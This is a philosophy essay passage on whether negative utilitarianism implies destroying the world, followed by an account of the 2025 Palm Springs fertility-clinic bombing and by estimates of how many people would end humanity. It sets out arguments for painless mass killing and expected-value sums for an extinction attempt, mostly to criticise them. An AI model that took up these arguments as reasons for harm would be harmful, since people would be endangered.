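Ord wrote in 2013 that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson replied with a list of philosophers who had, but several of them hold weak or heavily qualified versions. Two philosophers on the list, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, place themselves in "the negative utilitarian family" but endorse Smart's argument against the strong version.

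### One tortured life

The lexical-threshold version can be argued for independently, though it may look like a mere compromise. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives it from claims that many people would accept, though he does not say that we should accept the result. One is that some number of lives spent in torture, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The other is that adding happy people to the world makes it worse if enough people with even slightly bad lives are added too.

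The claim about torture implies that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a thousand of them, for example, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the claim. Enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any number of happy ones, so a single tortured life would too. It would therefore be better to add nobody to the world than to add one tortured person along with a trillion blissful ones.

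The proof assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "better than" is transitive, and that people whose lives are the same either way do not affect the comparison. Mogensen finds it plausible to reject the first assumption, but this does not help much, because some larger number of tortured lives would still outweigh any amount of happiness.

Someone will almost certainly live a tortured life in the future, so it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody else were ever born. Mogensen thinks this objection is less damaging than Smart's objection to the strong version, partly because the threshold could be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever reach it. The threshold could be that extreme, but it would then also exclude the real atrocities that lead people to believe in thresholds.

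### Killing everyone and replacing them

Critics often present Smart's argument as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. Smart thought it "does better in these matters", because a classical utilitarian can point to the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, thinks this is a mistake. He revives an objection described by Dale Jamieson in 1984, that a classical utilitarian would have no reason to oppose painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people took their place. If the new people would be happier, classical utilitarianism would make killing everyone a duty.

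Suppose that someone can replace humanity with a population that will have 1,500 units of happiness and 300 of suffering.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Strong negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let humanity continue | 1,000 | 100 | +900 | −100 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and replace them | 1,500 | 300 | +1,200 | −300 |

Replacement is now the best option for the classical utilitarian and the worst for the strong negative utilitarian. If the only choice were between replacing humanity and leaving it alone, the classical utilitarian would have to kill everyone and the strong negative utilitarian would have to refuse.

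The improvement could be tiny. Successors with 1,001 units of happiness and 100 of suffering would score +901, which is enough. The present world could even be a paradise without any suffering, as in one of Knutsson's cases, where the replacements would be only slightly better off. The matching case against negative utilitarianism is a paradise in which someone will suffer mildly and briefly. The killing could also cause suffering, as Knutsson and Vinding point out in an introduction to ethical views that give priority to suffering. If it added 200 units of agony to the example, replacement would still score +1,000.

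A classical utilitarian might also have to kill everyone without replacing them, if the future contained more suffering than happiness. J. J. C. Smart thought that only a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy, could reach this conclusion. Knutsson replies that the conclusion could follow even if everyone alive today were happy, as long as later generations were miserable enough.

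It also depends on whose welfare counts. Knutsson cites the economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave beef cattle 6 and 2 respectively, but caged hens −8 and −7, and they disagreed about chickens raised for meat (3 and −8). These ratings are judgment calls, but there are far more chickens than cattle, so a classical utilitarian who counts animals can't assume that the world's total welfare is positive.

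### Are the two cases alike?

Both theories judge an act only by the total that results, so neither gives independent weight to the fact that the people who die wanted to live. The two cases are the same in this respect, though a classical utilitarian could still point to several differences.

To justify killing everyone, Smart's negative utilitarian ruler needs only a weapon and an ordinary world with some suffering in it, while a classical utilitarian also needs either a supply of happier people to replace them or a bleak future. Knutsson objects that nobody has explained how to count possible situations, so it is unclear what it means to say that one theory leads to killing everyone in fewer of them. He may be right about all possible situations, but in the one Smart described, the theories have different implications if the world is happy on balance. This makes classical utilitarianism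 look safer but not right, since a person who would kill everybody only when replacements were available would still have a very strange attitude to the people being replaced.

Replacement also differs in that it leaves a flourishing world afterwards, which some people may find comforting. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a classical utilitarian, has written warmly about humans stepping aside for wiser and happier successors, though Knutsson does not know of any passage in which Tännsjö endorses killing anyone to make room for them. Replacement is much less bad than extinction without successors if extinction seems terrible because everything good would be gone, but it is just as bad if the horror is that someone would kill eight billion people, since the victims get nothing from their successors' happiness.

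Knutsson thinks another difference favours the negative utilitarian, which is that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. People put down badly injured animals, and police officers shoot attackers to save their victims. Hardly anyone thinks a wish to create extra happiness could justify killing.

But these examples are unlike most of the killing the world-exploder would do. The injured animal has little ahead of it except pain, and the attacker is responsible for the danger. Most people are in neither position, and a strong negative utilitarian would have to kill a contented person to spare them a headache. Knutsson answers that the contented person has nothing to lose, because there is no such thing as positive well-being. He reports never having noticed an experience of his own that he would call better than neutral, and says that even major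 accomplishments have mainly brought him relief. Plenty of people would report the opposite, and he accepts that the disagreement may rest on fundamental judgments that nobody can argue further.

Knutsson's main claim holds despite these doubts. Classical utilitarians can't use Smart's argument to show that their theory is better unless they can explain why killing and replacing everyone is acceptable, or why their theory doesn't imply that it is. This doesn't show that negative utilitarianism is true, because someone who thinks that killing everyone would be wrong whether or not they were replaced can reject both theories.

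Utilitarians of either kind might reply that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against killing, than by calculating the effects of each act. Knutsson rejects this defence for both kinds, because the rules are only a means to the best total, and killing everyone would still be right whenever it produced that total. And if people should ever calculate, a decision about the whole future would be a good time to do it. Saying that the attempt would fail in practice does not help either, because it does not change the principle.

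### Reducing suffering and eliminating it

The Popperian philosophers Harry Acton and John Watkins discussed Smart's argument in a 1963 symposium. Acton agreed that sudden, painless destruction would be an effective way to eliminate suffering, but insisted that eliminating suffering is different from reducing it, and that Popper had asked only for reduction. J. J. C. Smart replied that this was like saying that zero isn't a number.

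He was right about the theory as philosophers usually state it. If the options leave 100, 50 and 0 units of suffering, minimizing suffering means choosing the one that leaves 0. Acton's distinction would matter if the principle were to reduce suffering among people who go on living. But that principle needs a reason why killing a person doesn't count as reducing their suffering, and the natural reason is that killing them is wrong, which adds a rule against killing that the original theory did not contain.

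Watkins, who described himself as a "sort of negative utilitarian", argued that life might evolve again after the explosion and bring suffering back. Tabatabaei (2026), in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, reports the obvious reply that even a few million years without suffering would be an improvement by the theory's own standard. Watkins's argument also would not apply to the asteroid that Crisp (2022) imagines in *Pessimism about the Future*, which destroys all sentient life and releases gases that prevent it from ever evolving again.

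Tabatabaei thinks that defenders who rely on practical obstacles, or on the distinction between reducing and eliminating suffering, miss the real danger, which is that people who start by trying to reduce suffering can gradually move on to getting rid of whatever causes it, and eventually of the sufferer. His examples range from people who cut off a painful relationship instead of repairing it to parents who kill their children to spare them a future they think will be unbearable. These show that some people do reason like this on a small scale. But whether this psychological tendency leads negative utilitarians to violence is a separate question from what their theory implies. Tabatabaei agrees with Ninian Smart about what the theory implies.

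### Accepting the conclusion

A negative utilitarian can also deny that killing everyone would be wrong. The independent scholar Karim Akerma comes close to this position in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"* (2023). He imagines a scientist who can make the Earth vanish in a thousandth of a second. Akerma concludes that this would harm no one, because nobody would have time to feel pain or learn that their wishes had been ignored, and nobody would be left to grieve.

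Akerma acknowledges that his reasoning makes killing one person in a robbery more reprehensible than instantly abolishing the human race, because the robber leaves behind a society that suffers from the crime. He calls this result "grotesquely counterintuitive". He adds that he would not press the button himself, both because he would be afraid that it wouldn't work and because he could not overcome his own drive to survive. He accepts most of the reasoning behind the button but would still not meet the doomsday-button test, so agreeing with the argument is a poor guide to what someone would do.

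It is difficult to accept the conclusion about the world without also accepting that it can be right to kill individuals painlessly. Akerma considers a man alone on an island who is suffering but has written in his diary that he wants to live. If someone killed him instantly out of pity, and his family never found out, Akerma thinks the killing would have done no harm. Ninian Smart had already applied the theory to individual killings, imagining a state that licensed painless murder and told mourners to be glad for the victim.

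Ord similarly argues that the theory would make the death of a negative utilitarian's mother "astoundingly good". Knutsson finds this uncharitable. He says her death would only be less bad than the alternative, as when someone puts down a moose that a car has hit, and he would describe his own mother's suffering as moderate at most. His complaint about Ord's wording is fair, but if suffering is all that counts and she has some ahead of her, her painless death is still the better outcome unless her life spares other people enough suffering. The objection also applies to people who live alone and would not be missed, so it matters even if an instantaneous end of the world is too fanciful to worry about.

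### Counting frustrated preferences

Some negative utilitarians revise their account of what is bad for a person. Most people want to go on living and have plans that death would ruin. If thwarting these desires and plans is bad for them, even if they never feel it, killing everyone would do enormous harm. Knutsson gives the example of a 25-year-old negative utilitarian whose life's goal is to reduce suffering and who would lose all her projects if she died. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, found every version of negative utilitarianism based on pleasure and pain unsatisfactory, but thought that two versions based on preferences deserved further study.

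Akerma rejects this reply because he thinks a preference can be violated only while the person who holds it exists. Many people disagree, and believe, for example, that we wrong a dead woman if we break a promise we made to her.

Even if Akerma is wrong, the reply fails if the future contains enough suffering and frustrated wishes. Suppose that killing everyone would frustrate wishes worth 400 units. That is worse than the 100 units of suffering in the example, so a negative utilitarian who counts preferences would not kill everyone. But 100 units assumes a fairly short or comfortable future. Over thousands of generations, people who are not yet born will also suffer, fail at their projects and die when they don't want to. If all this adds up to 10,000 units, the same negative utilitarian would prefer to kill everyone now and accept the 400. So the reply rules out killing everyone only if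 humanity's future is short or very pleasant, and it is strange for the wrongness of killing everyone to depend on that.

### Adding rights against killing

Matti Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) proposes a version of negative utilitarianism meant to avoid Smart's conclusion. In this version, people have two basic needs, not to suffer and to run their own lives, and frustrating either is equally bad. If an act would meet some people's needs by frustrating other people's, Häyry leaves the case to a wider ethical inquiry instead of adding up the totals.

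On this theory, nobody may press what Häyry calls the Big Red Button on everyone else's behalf. It lets anyone who is tired of living choose death for themselves, but not impose it on people who would rather go on. He thinks extinction would be rational if every human agreed to it, but not a duty. He extends some of this protection to animals, because they generally try to stay alive even though they can't give or refuse consent.

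Häyry's treatment of the button fits poorly with his argument about having children. He argues that possible future children can't agree to the suffering that life would bring them, so people have a strong duty, at least at first sight, not to reproduce. Because the parents' needs conflict with the children's, he defers the decision. But if nobody presses the button, many of those children will be born. Their needs should count too, so the case should be deferred, not settled by humanity's wish to continue. Häyry leaves deferred cases to considerations outside his theory, so the theory alone might not forbid pressing the button.

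A simple right not to be killed would forbid destroying the world, and Tabatabaei recommends adding a right to life for this reason. J. J. C. Smart described the problem with such rules in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). If people have to follow rules regardless of the consequences, the rules must lead to avoidable misery in some possible cases. Suppose killing one innocent person would save a million others from torture. An absolute right forbids it, which is hard to accept for anyone drawn to negative utilitarianism by the horror of torture. The right could instead be overridden when that would prevent enough suffering. But destroying the world would prevent all future suffering, so a right that can be overridden to save a million people from torture could presumably also be overridden by the world-exploder.

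### Better, but still wrong

The remaining option is to reject pure consequentialism, the idea that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. Someone could then believe that an empty world would be better but that nobody may bring it about. This is Mogensen's other reason for thinking that his version survives Smart's objection, since it ranks populations from better to worse without by itself implying what anyone should do. Mogensen mentions recent work by Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick, who argue that we may have strong reasons to conserve humanity that don't come from adding up the value of future lives.

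Knutsson and Vinding similarly note that a person could believe both that nothing in the world is good and that destroying anything is wrong. They think that Smart's argument, if it succeeds, defeats only one theory and leaves many other ways of giving priority to suffering. It doesn't show that happiness can make up for torture.

Non-consequentialist rules still need careful wording. Knutsson and Vinding cite the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, who held that it is always unacceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives when this involves someone else's death or unbearable suffering. This rule clearly forbids killing us to make room for happier successors, provided the successors' lives would be acceptable anyway. It is much less clear whether the rule forbids Ninian Smart's ruler from killing people with acceptable lives to spare others from unbearable ones.

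This position also has a weakness, which Crisp's asteroid shows. A person who thinks that an empty world would be better, but that it would be wrong to kill to bring it about, has a firm reason not to press the button. A rule against killing does not apply to the asteroid, because nobody launches it. Unless the person also accepts something like Scheffler's or Frick's reasons for conserving humanity, they have no comparable reason to deflect it.

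## Do people who think life is not worth its suffering turn to violence?

Until 2025 the answer seemed to be no. In May of that year Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Akil Davis, who ran the FBI's Los Angeles office, said that the antinatalist movement had existed for at least ten years but that "this is the first time we've seen an act of violence" from it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). Bartkus used several names for his beliefs, and officials and reporters added others. These names refer to quite different positions, and most people who hold them have no reason to turn to violence.

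### Four positions that people confuse

| Position | Central claim | What follows about killing people |
|---|---|---|
| Antinatalism | It is wrong to have children | Nothing, without further premises |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Reducing suffering has priority over other aims | It depends on the version; most versions can forbid it |
| Efilism | All sentient life should end | It depends on whether people may be forced |
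| Pro-mortalism | Death is better than continued life | Nothing, unless one may impose death on people who refuse it |

Antinatalists object to starting lives, but they can consistently want existing people to go on living, just as someone can regret starting a doctorate and still think it worth finishing. Les Knight wants humanity to die out by choice, and Matti Häyry argues for a strong duty not to reproduce, but both oppose killing people who want to live.

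Suffering-focused ethics is a large family of views that includes strong negative utilitarianism. Knutsson and Vinding also include views that protect people's lives and autonomy with separate rights, views about what kind of person to be, and views that apply mainly to politics. Ninian Smart's argument about destroying the world therefore applies to only some suffering-focused views.

Efilism takes its name from "life" spelled backwards. Doug Kari, a journalist and lawyer who covered the bombing for the Long Beach Post, traces it to Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man who has spent years promoting it in YouTube videos. Descriptions of efilism differ on whether people should choose extinction by not having children or whether someone may force it on them. This disagreement matters less because efilists want animals to disappear too. A deer cannot decide to stop breeding for the sake of its descendants,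 so someone would have to decide for it. An efilist who seriously wants all sentient life to end has therefore already accepted imposing extinction on creatures that have not agreed to it, though not necessarily on people.

Pro-mortalism is a claim about what is good for a person, so it applies first to suicide. To justify murder, a pro-mortalist would also have to believe that it is right to kill people for their own good against their will. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders believed something similar about the outsiders they killed, but for religious reasons.

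A person can hold several of these positions at once, and Bartkus seems to have held at least three. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes his attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it defines as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that "non-existence is best". The first belief is antinatalist and the second is closer to pro-mortalism. Neither is a reason to hurt anyone, so the definition doesn't explain what made Bartkus different from other people who hold these beliefs.

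### Practical reasons not to try

Strong negative utilitarians are the hardest case, because their theory contains no rule against killing. Some of its defenders give practical reasons against killing instead. The most obvious is that an attempt to end all suffering would almost certainly fail and leave behind injured, bereaved and frightened people who would otherwise have been fine.

Suppose that a successful attempt would prevent 100 units of suffering and a failed one would add 50. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt changes the expected amount of suffering by

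50(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 50 − 150*p*.

This is below zero only if *p* is greater than one third. An attempt with a 1 percent chance of success would add 48.5 units on average, so a negative utilitarian who accepted these figures would have to decide against it.

The attempt would need more than a one-third chance of success to be better than doing nothing, but a person who cares about suffering has better options than doing nothing. Knutsson and Vinding suggest working against factory farming, helping the people who are worst off, and reducing the risk that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale. If such work would prevent 10 units of suffering, the attempt would need more than a 40 percent chance of success to be the better choice.

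Life might also evolve again afterwards, as John Watkins pointed out in the 1960s. If there were an even chance of it evolving again and bringing all the suffering back, success would prevent only 50 units on average. The threshold against doing nothing would then rise from one third to one half.

This reasoning depends on invented numbers, and different ones give a very different answer. Suppose success would prevent a million units, because the future would otherwise be long and miserable, while failure would still add only 50. A chance of success of about 1 in 20,000 would then be enough. Someone who expects such a future might well believe the stakes are this lopsided. The best reply is that failure could also have very long-lasting consequences. The survivors of a war or pandemic that killed most people might build a crueller society than ours, and if that added half a million units,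 the threshold would be back at one third. Nobody knows how to estimate either figure, so a person who badly wanted to act could probably choose numbers that justified it.

Violence also drives away allies. People who want to reduce suffering depend on lawmakers, charities and researchers, most of whom don't share their philosophy. An attack in the name of reducing suffering would make these allies much less willing to cooperate, even if the police stopped it before anyone was hurt. It can also discredit peaceful people who use the same words as the attacker.

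Moral uncertainty is a somewhat different reason against violence. Someone who thinks strong negative utilitarianism is probably true should still be very reluctant to do something irreversible because of it. If the theory is false, killing everyone would be about the worst thing a person could do. A better weapon would weaken the argument that an attack is likely to fail, but it would not weaken this one. However, moral uncertainty only restrains people who have doubts about the theory.

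None of this rules out killing in principle. A negative utilitarian who holds back only because the chance of success is 1 percent would, on the figures above, have to go ahead if new technology raised the chance to 90 percent. The restraint also depends on people making the calculation before they act, and there is little sign that Bartkus did.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old resident of Twentynine Palms, drove a car bomb to the American Reproductive Centers clinic and detonated it. He died in the explosion. Four bystanders went to hospital and were later released, according to Kari.

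OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that the clinic was closed at the time and that the blast damaged no embryos. But the explosion gutted the building and spread debris across 250 yards. The FBI called the site "probably the largest bombing scene that we've had in Southern California". *Clinic bombing*, The Palm Springs Post's index of its coverage, puts damage to businesses in the area at an estimated $6 million to $12 million.

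Four days after the bombing, Daniel Jongyon Park, 32, of Kent, Washington, flew to Europe. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May and deported him, and FBI agents arrested him when he landed in New York on 3 June. Prosecutors charged him with providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison. They alleged that in January he had sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate, which is used in fertilizer and homemade bombs, and that he had paid for another 90 pounds in the days before the attack. From 25 January to 8 February, he had also stayed at Bartkus's house, where the two were "running experiments" in a garage. Three days before Park arrived, according to the Justice Department, Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions.

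Investigators thought Park shared Bartkus's views. Davis said Park had posted about them online since 2016 and seemed to be trying to recruit others. He described the two as equals who had met in internet forums. "They don't believe people should exist," he said. No law enforcement agency had really been tracking either of them.

Park died before any court could test these allegations. Staff at the federal jail in Los Angeles found him unresponsive on 24 June, and he died in hospital, according to the Bureau of Prisons statement in ABC News' *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody* (2025). The Korea Daily's *Palm Springs Bombing Accomplice Jumps to Death in LA Federal Jail* cites a Los Angeles Times report that he killed himself, though the medical examiner had not yet given an official cause of death. With both men dead, no trial will establish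 how much Park knew about the target or how much of the plan was his. The physical evidence about Bartkus is much stronger, since agents found large quantities of bomb-making chemicals in his garage.

### Why he did it

Bartkus left a website with a manifesto and a 30-minute recording, which his father told reporters was authentic. The Intercept (2025) quotes the manifesto as saying that once "the truth (Efilism)" had won, "we" could "begin the process of sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". He had also set up a phone to film the explosion. According to an FBI affidavit, it contained a picture of his car parked outside the clinic, labelled "Promortalism".

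In the recording he gave a more personal reason: "Basically, it just comes down to, I'm angry that I exist." He complained that nobody had got his consent to bring him into the world. He chose a fertility clinic because he saw IVF as "kinda the epitome of pro-life ideology". By "pro-life" he apparently meant the belief that life is worth creating, since opponents of abortion are often uneasy about IVF.

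His complaint about consent is a poor argument for what he did. If it is wrong to create people because they can't agree to it, it is hard to see how it could be right to risk killing people who haven't agreed to that either. He knew about the risk, because according to the affidavit he acknowledged in the manifesto that he was "causing destruction and possibly death". (He may have tried to limit it by attacking on a Saturday, when the clinic was closed, but he set off an enormous bomb in the middle of a city and was lucky that nobody else died.)

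One possible explanation for the bombing, which doesn't involve philosophy, is that Bartkus had already decided to die and wanted his death to stand for something. His close friend Sophie, who ran social media sites that made a case for suicide, had died in April. Her partner allegedly shot her, and told police that she had asked him to. She and Bartkus had reportedly agreed that if one of them died, the other would soon follow, and he wrote on his website that his main motive was suicide.

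But grief is probably not the whole explanation. If the allegations are right, Bartkus was researching explosives and running experiments with Park in January and February, at least two months before Sophie died. Her death may have determined when he attacked, or turned an interest in explosives into a plan to die, but it can't have started his interest in making them. He had also built rockets for years, so the early experiments may not have been preparations for this attack. He would not have needed a fertility clinic if he had only wanted to kill himself, so his beliefs are still the best explanation for the target.

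He therefore fits two of Torres's types. He had a private grievance, as lone actors do, but it was about having been born, which is as much a philosophical complaint as a personal one. According to Lawfare, the FBI described his views as "nihilistic". The word fits his despair but is misleading about his doctrine, because nihilists ordinarily think that nothing matters, whereas efilists think suffering matters so much that all life should end.

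### How efilists and others responded

Mosher, who invented efilism, denied knowing anything about the bombing and rejected responsibility for it. His denial may well be true, but it is little evidence of what his followers thought. Reddit banned its efilism group for breaking its rules against inciting violence. The group had more than 10,000 members, and Bartkus had recommended it on his website. The ban removed the most obvious place to find out how ordinary efilists had reacted to the bombing and whether any of them approved.

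The bombing did almost nothing but add to suffering. It injured four people, damaged dozens of businesses and lost efilists their largest known meeting place, and there is no sign that it prevented any births. The clinic moved its embryos out of the damaged building and, almost a year later, broke ground on a new one, which it hoped to have fully operating by 2027. Its owner, Maher Abdallah, offered to pay for Bartkus's funeral. NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Owner Reflects on Forgiveness* (2026) explains that he saw Bartkus's father as a fellow victim who had lost a son.

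The practical argument against violence was right about this attack, but it did not stop Bartkus. It might still restrain a careful negative utilitarian with an effective weapon, who would be more dangerous than an angry one with a car bomb, but we can't tell from his attack whether it would.

### Has anyone now killed for negative utilitarianism?

In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that, as far as they knew, no non-state actor had "explicitly adopted" strong negative utilitarianism. They count individuals as well as groups, so Bartkus would qualify if he held the view, whether or not two men who met online amount to a group.

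Bartkus came close to negative utilitarianism. He called efilism the truth, and efilists want a world without any sentient life, an outcome that Ninian Smart's argument also supports once it includes animals. Some descriptions of efilism call it a negative utilitarian ideology. But the reasons Bartkus gave in the recording were his anger and his lack of consent, and a strong negative utilitarian gives no weight to consent except where ignoring it causes suffering. Someone could want all life to end because nobody agreed to be born, without any view on adding up pain.

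Their statement was correct when they made it, and probably still is if "explicitly adopted" means adopting the theory itself, but it is less reassuring now. In 2023 their only example of a negative utilitarian killer was fictional. Since then, someone with a closely related belief, who apparently found a partner through it, has carried out a real bombing. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought a shared ideology was the most likely thing to unite a group that wanted to end humanity, and this belief seems to have united two people, if the allegations about Park are true.

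It is less clear that Bartkus was omnicidal. Sterilizing the planet could mean killing everything on it or only preventing any more births. He also expected it to begin only after efilism had won, which suggests that he hoped to persuade people first. He set up an online countdown and a camera for the bombing, so he plainly wanted an audience, as James Lee did at the Discovery Channel. He would quite possibly have pressed a doomsday button, but his actions can be explained without assuming that he wanted everyone dead.

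Karim Akerma defended the instant abolition of humanity in careful detail, but would not himself press a button that brought it about. Bartkus, who built a bomb, summed up his reasons as anger at existing. An intelligence agency that looked for the most rigorous pessimists would probably have missed Bartkus and studied Akerma instead.

No later attack by an antinatalist or efilist seems to have drawn similar attention by late 2026. A small or foiled attack could easily have gone unnoticed outside the local area, particularly if police recorded it as a suicide or as nihilistic violence. Eighteen months is also a short time to judge whether Bartkus will have imitators.

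## How rare are people who would end humanity?

Nobody has counted the people who would end humanity, so nobody knows how rare they are. Counting them would be hard, since anyone seriously planning to kill everybody would have good reason to lie about it. Researchers rely instead on lists of notorious individuals, records of terrorist attacks and accounts of failed plots, all of which leave people out.

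### Lists, databases and failed plots

Torres's 2018 survey of individuals is the fullest list. It includes people who wished for human extinction, but also people who wanted enormous genocides, the fall of civilization or an apocalypse, so many of them may not be strictly omnicidal. It also leaves out anyone whose wishes nobody recorded. The essay *Who shapes global risk* describes this survey and Torres's other 2018 paper as attempts to catalogue the kinds of agent that could destroy the world. Such a catalogue needs only one example of each kind, so even a perfect one would be little evidence of how many such people exist. The historical examples that Torres gave for each category in 2023 have the same limitation.

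Terrorism databases record attacks, so they miss people who want everyone dead but never attack. They can also miss some who do. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that many definitions of terrorism, including the FBI's, require an attempt to intimidate or coerce. An attacker who expected to kill everyone might not qualify, because nobody would be left to intimidate. The Global Terrorism Database is a little more inclusive, because it doesn't strictly require evidence of coercion or of a message. But a researcher using it would still have to work out what each attacker ultimately wanted, which is rarely obvious from an attack on a school or a train.

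Failed plots are better evidence of serious intent, but Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that a successful attempt might look quite different from the failures. RISE failed because it recruited two people who went to the police. Someone who worked alone, told no one and eventually gave up would leave no trace. The records also can't include a successful attempt to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to record it.

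A reader asked David Althaus, who had written about the dangers of malevolent leaders, whether anyone had tried to estimate the number of omnicidal actors. He replied that he knew of no quantitative estimates. He was more interested in people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who would not have wanted to destroy the world and who he thought were plausibly a much larger group. No estimate of the number of omnicidal people seems to have appeared since, though several surveys have measured attitudes that sound related.

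### What surveys measure

*Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) studied the "Need for Chaos", a desire to destroy the established order, in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. According to *“Need for chaos” study shows some people only support disruptive activism* (Sanchez, 2022), it surveyed 12,250 people and found that about 20 percent supported chaos to some degree. A considerable fraction of them wanted to rebuild society afterwards. Few people agreed with statements that express enjoyment of destruction for its own sake, such as "I get a kick when natural disasters strike in foreign countries".

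Another statement on the scale comes closer to omnicide. It describes fantasizing about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. This is roughly RISE's plan, except that nature does the killing, and some people still survive. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) notes that in earlier research the most common score on the original scale was the lowest possible one. It also treats the need for chaos as a mindset that can fluctuate rather than a fixed trait, so different people may agree with such statements from one year to the next.

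Althaus later helped to survey 1,084 people in six countries about whether they wanted evil people to suffer forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, consistently supported creating a hell for this purpose and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. These answers are alarming, but this wish differs from wanting to end humanity because it requires the victims to stay alive. In another study, cited in *What is malevolence*, over 16 percent of more than 37,000 respondents said they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. Many of them presumably wouldn't act on this, since ordinary life would otherwise be much more violent than it is.

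A survey that asked directly about the doomsday button would not help much either. If 12,250 people answered and none said they would press it, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 4,000 (at the 95 percent confidence level), or two million people worldwide. False answers are an even bigger problem. If one respondent in a thousand said yes as a joke, or without reading the question, the results would suggest that eight million people wanted to end humanity, even if the real number were 80.

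### The argument from large numbers

Without a count, most writers argue from the size of the world's population, as Kallenborn and Ackerman do when they expect at least a handful of people to want everyone dead. They quote Martin Rees, who imagined millions of people with their fingers on the button of a doomsday machine and warned that a single irrational act "could do us all in". (He thought a single error could too.)

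Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small share of people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He argues that human character and circumstances are so varied that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. Ordinary incentives would not stop the apocalyptic residual, so he considers surveillance instead.

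The apocalyptic residual is a much broader group than omnicidal people. It includes extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what would happen. Bostrom also counts civilization as devastated if 15 percent of the world's population dies. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and hundreds of people each destroy a city, though none of them needs to want to do more than that.

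The argument from large numbers is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on an assumed probability. If each person has a one in 100 million chance of being omnicidal, the law of large numbers implies that there are roughly 80 such people. If the chance is one in 100 billion, the expected number is 0.08, and most likely there are none. Human variety doesn't show that anyone wants to end humanity either, because there are far more possible wishes than people to hold them. People like Eric Harris are better evidence that the number is above zero, although even he kept making exceptions.

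The share can also change over time. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković complains that Bostrom paid little attention to what makes someone join the apocalyptic residual, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members. His main illustration is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and Harris, Kaczynski and Asahara all grew up in democracies, though that may be partly because dictatorships have little reason to publicize such people. But Ćirković is right that the residual's size can change, so an estimate made today could be badly wrong in twenty years.

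### What different numbers would mean

Invented figures can at least show how much the answer matters. If *n* people want to end humanity, and each has a chance *q* of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If one person in 100 million is omnicidal, there are 80 worldwide, and on average fewer than one in a country the size of Germany. The total risk is about 0.008 percent a year if each has a one-in-a-million chance of success per year, but about 55 percent a year if each has a one-in-a-hundred chance. At the higher rate, humanity has about one chance in 3,000 of lasting a decade.

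| Omnicidal people | Each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one per billion) | 0.0008% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 80 (one per 100 million) | 0.008% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 800 (one per 10 million) | 0.08% | 8% | Over 99.9% |

As long as the total risk is small, making omnicidal people ten times as common raises it about as much as making each of them ten times as likely to succeed. So not knowing whether there are 8 or 800 of them leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of about 100. Their chance of success, which depends mostly on what weapons they can get, is probably even more uncertain.

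Like Torres's calculation about accidental button presses, the formula treats each person as independent of the others, which could be badly wrong. Suppose all 80 people rely on the same technique, which has a 1 percent chance of working in any given year. Each person still has a 1 percent chance, but they all succeed or fail together, so the total risk that year is 1 percent instead of 55 percent. Imitation could instead raise the risk. Bostrom thinks that one nuclear attack by an individual would give other people the idea, and a failed attempt to end humanity might do the same.

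### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used almost the same formula to estimate how long a civilization would last once many people could destroy it. In his model, *E* is the number of people, states or other actors with the means to end civilization, and *P* is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *Ey*. It has an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

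Sotos assumes that *E* and *P* stay constant, that the actors are independent, and that the first use of the weapon always works. He was trying to explain why we haven't heard from aliens, so in his model a civilization ends when it can no longer communicate across space, which could happen well before extinction. He puts *E* at about 2 for Earth today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

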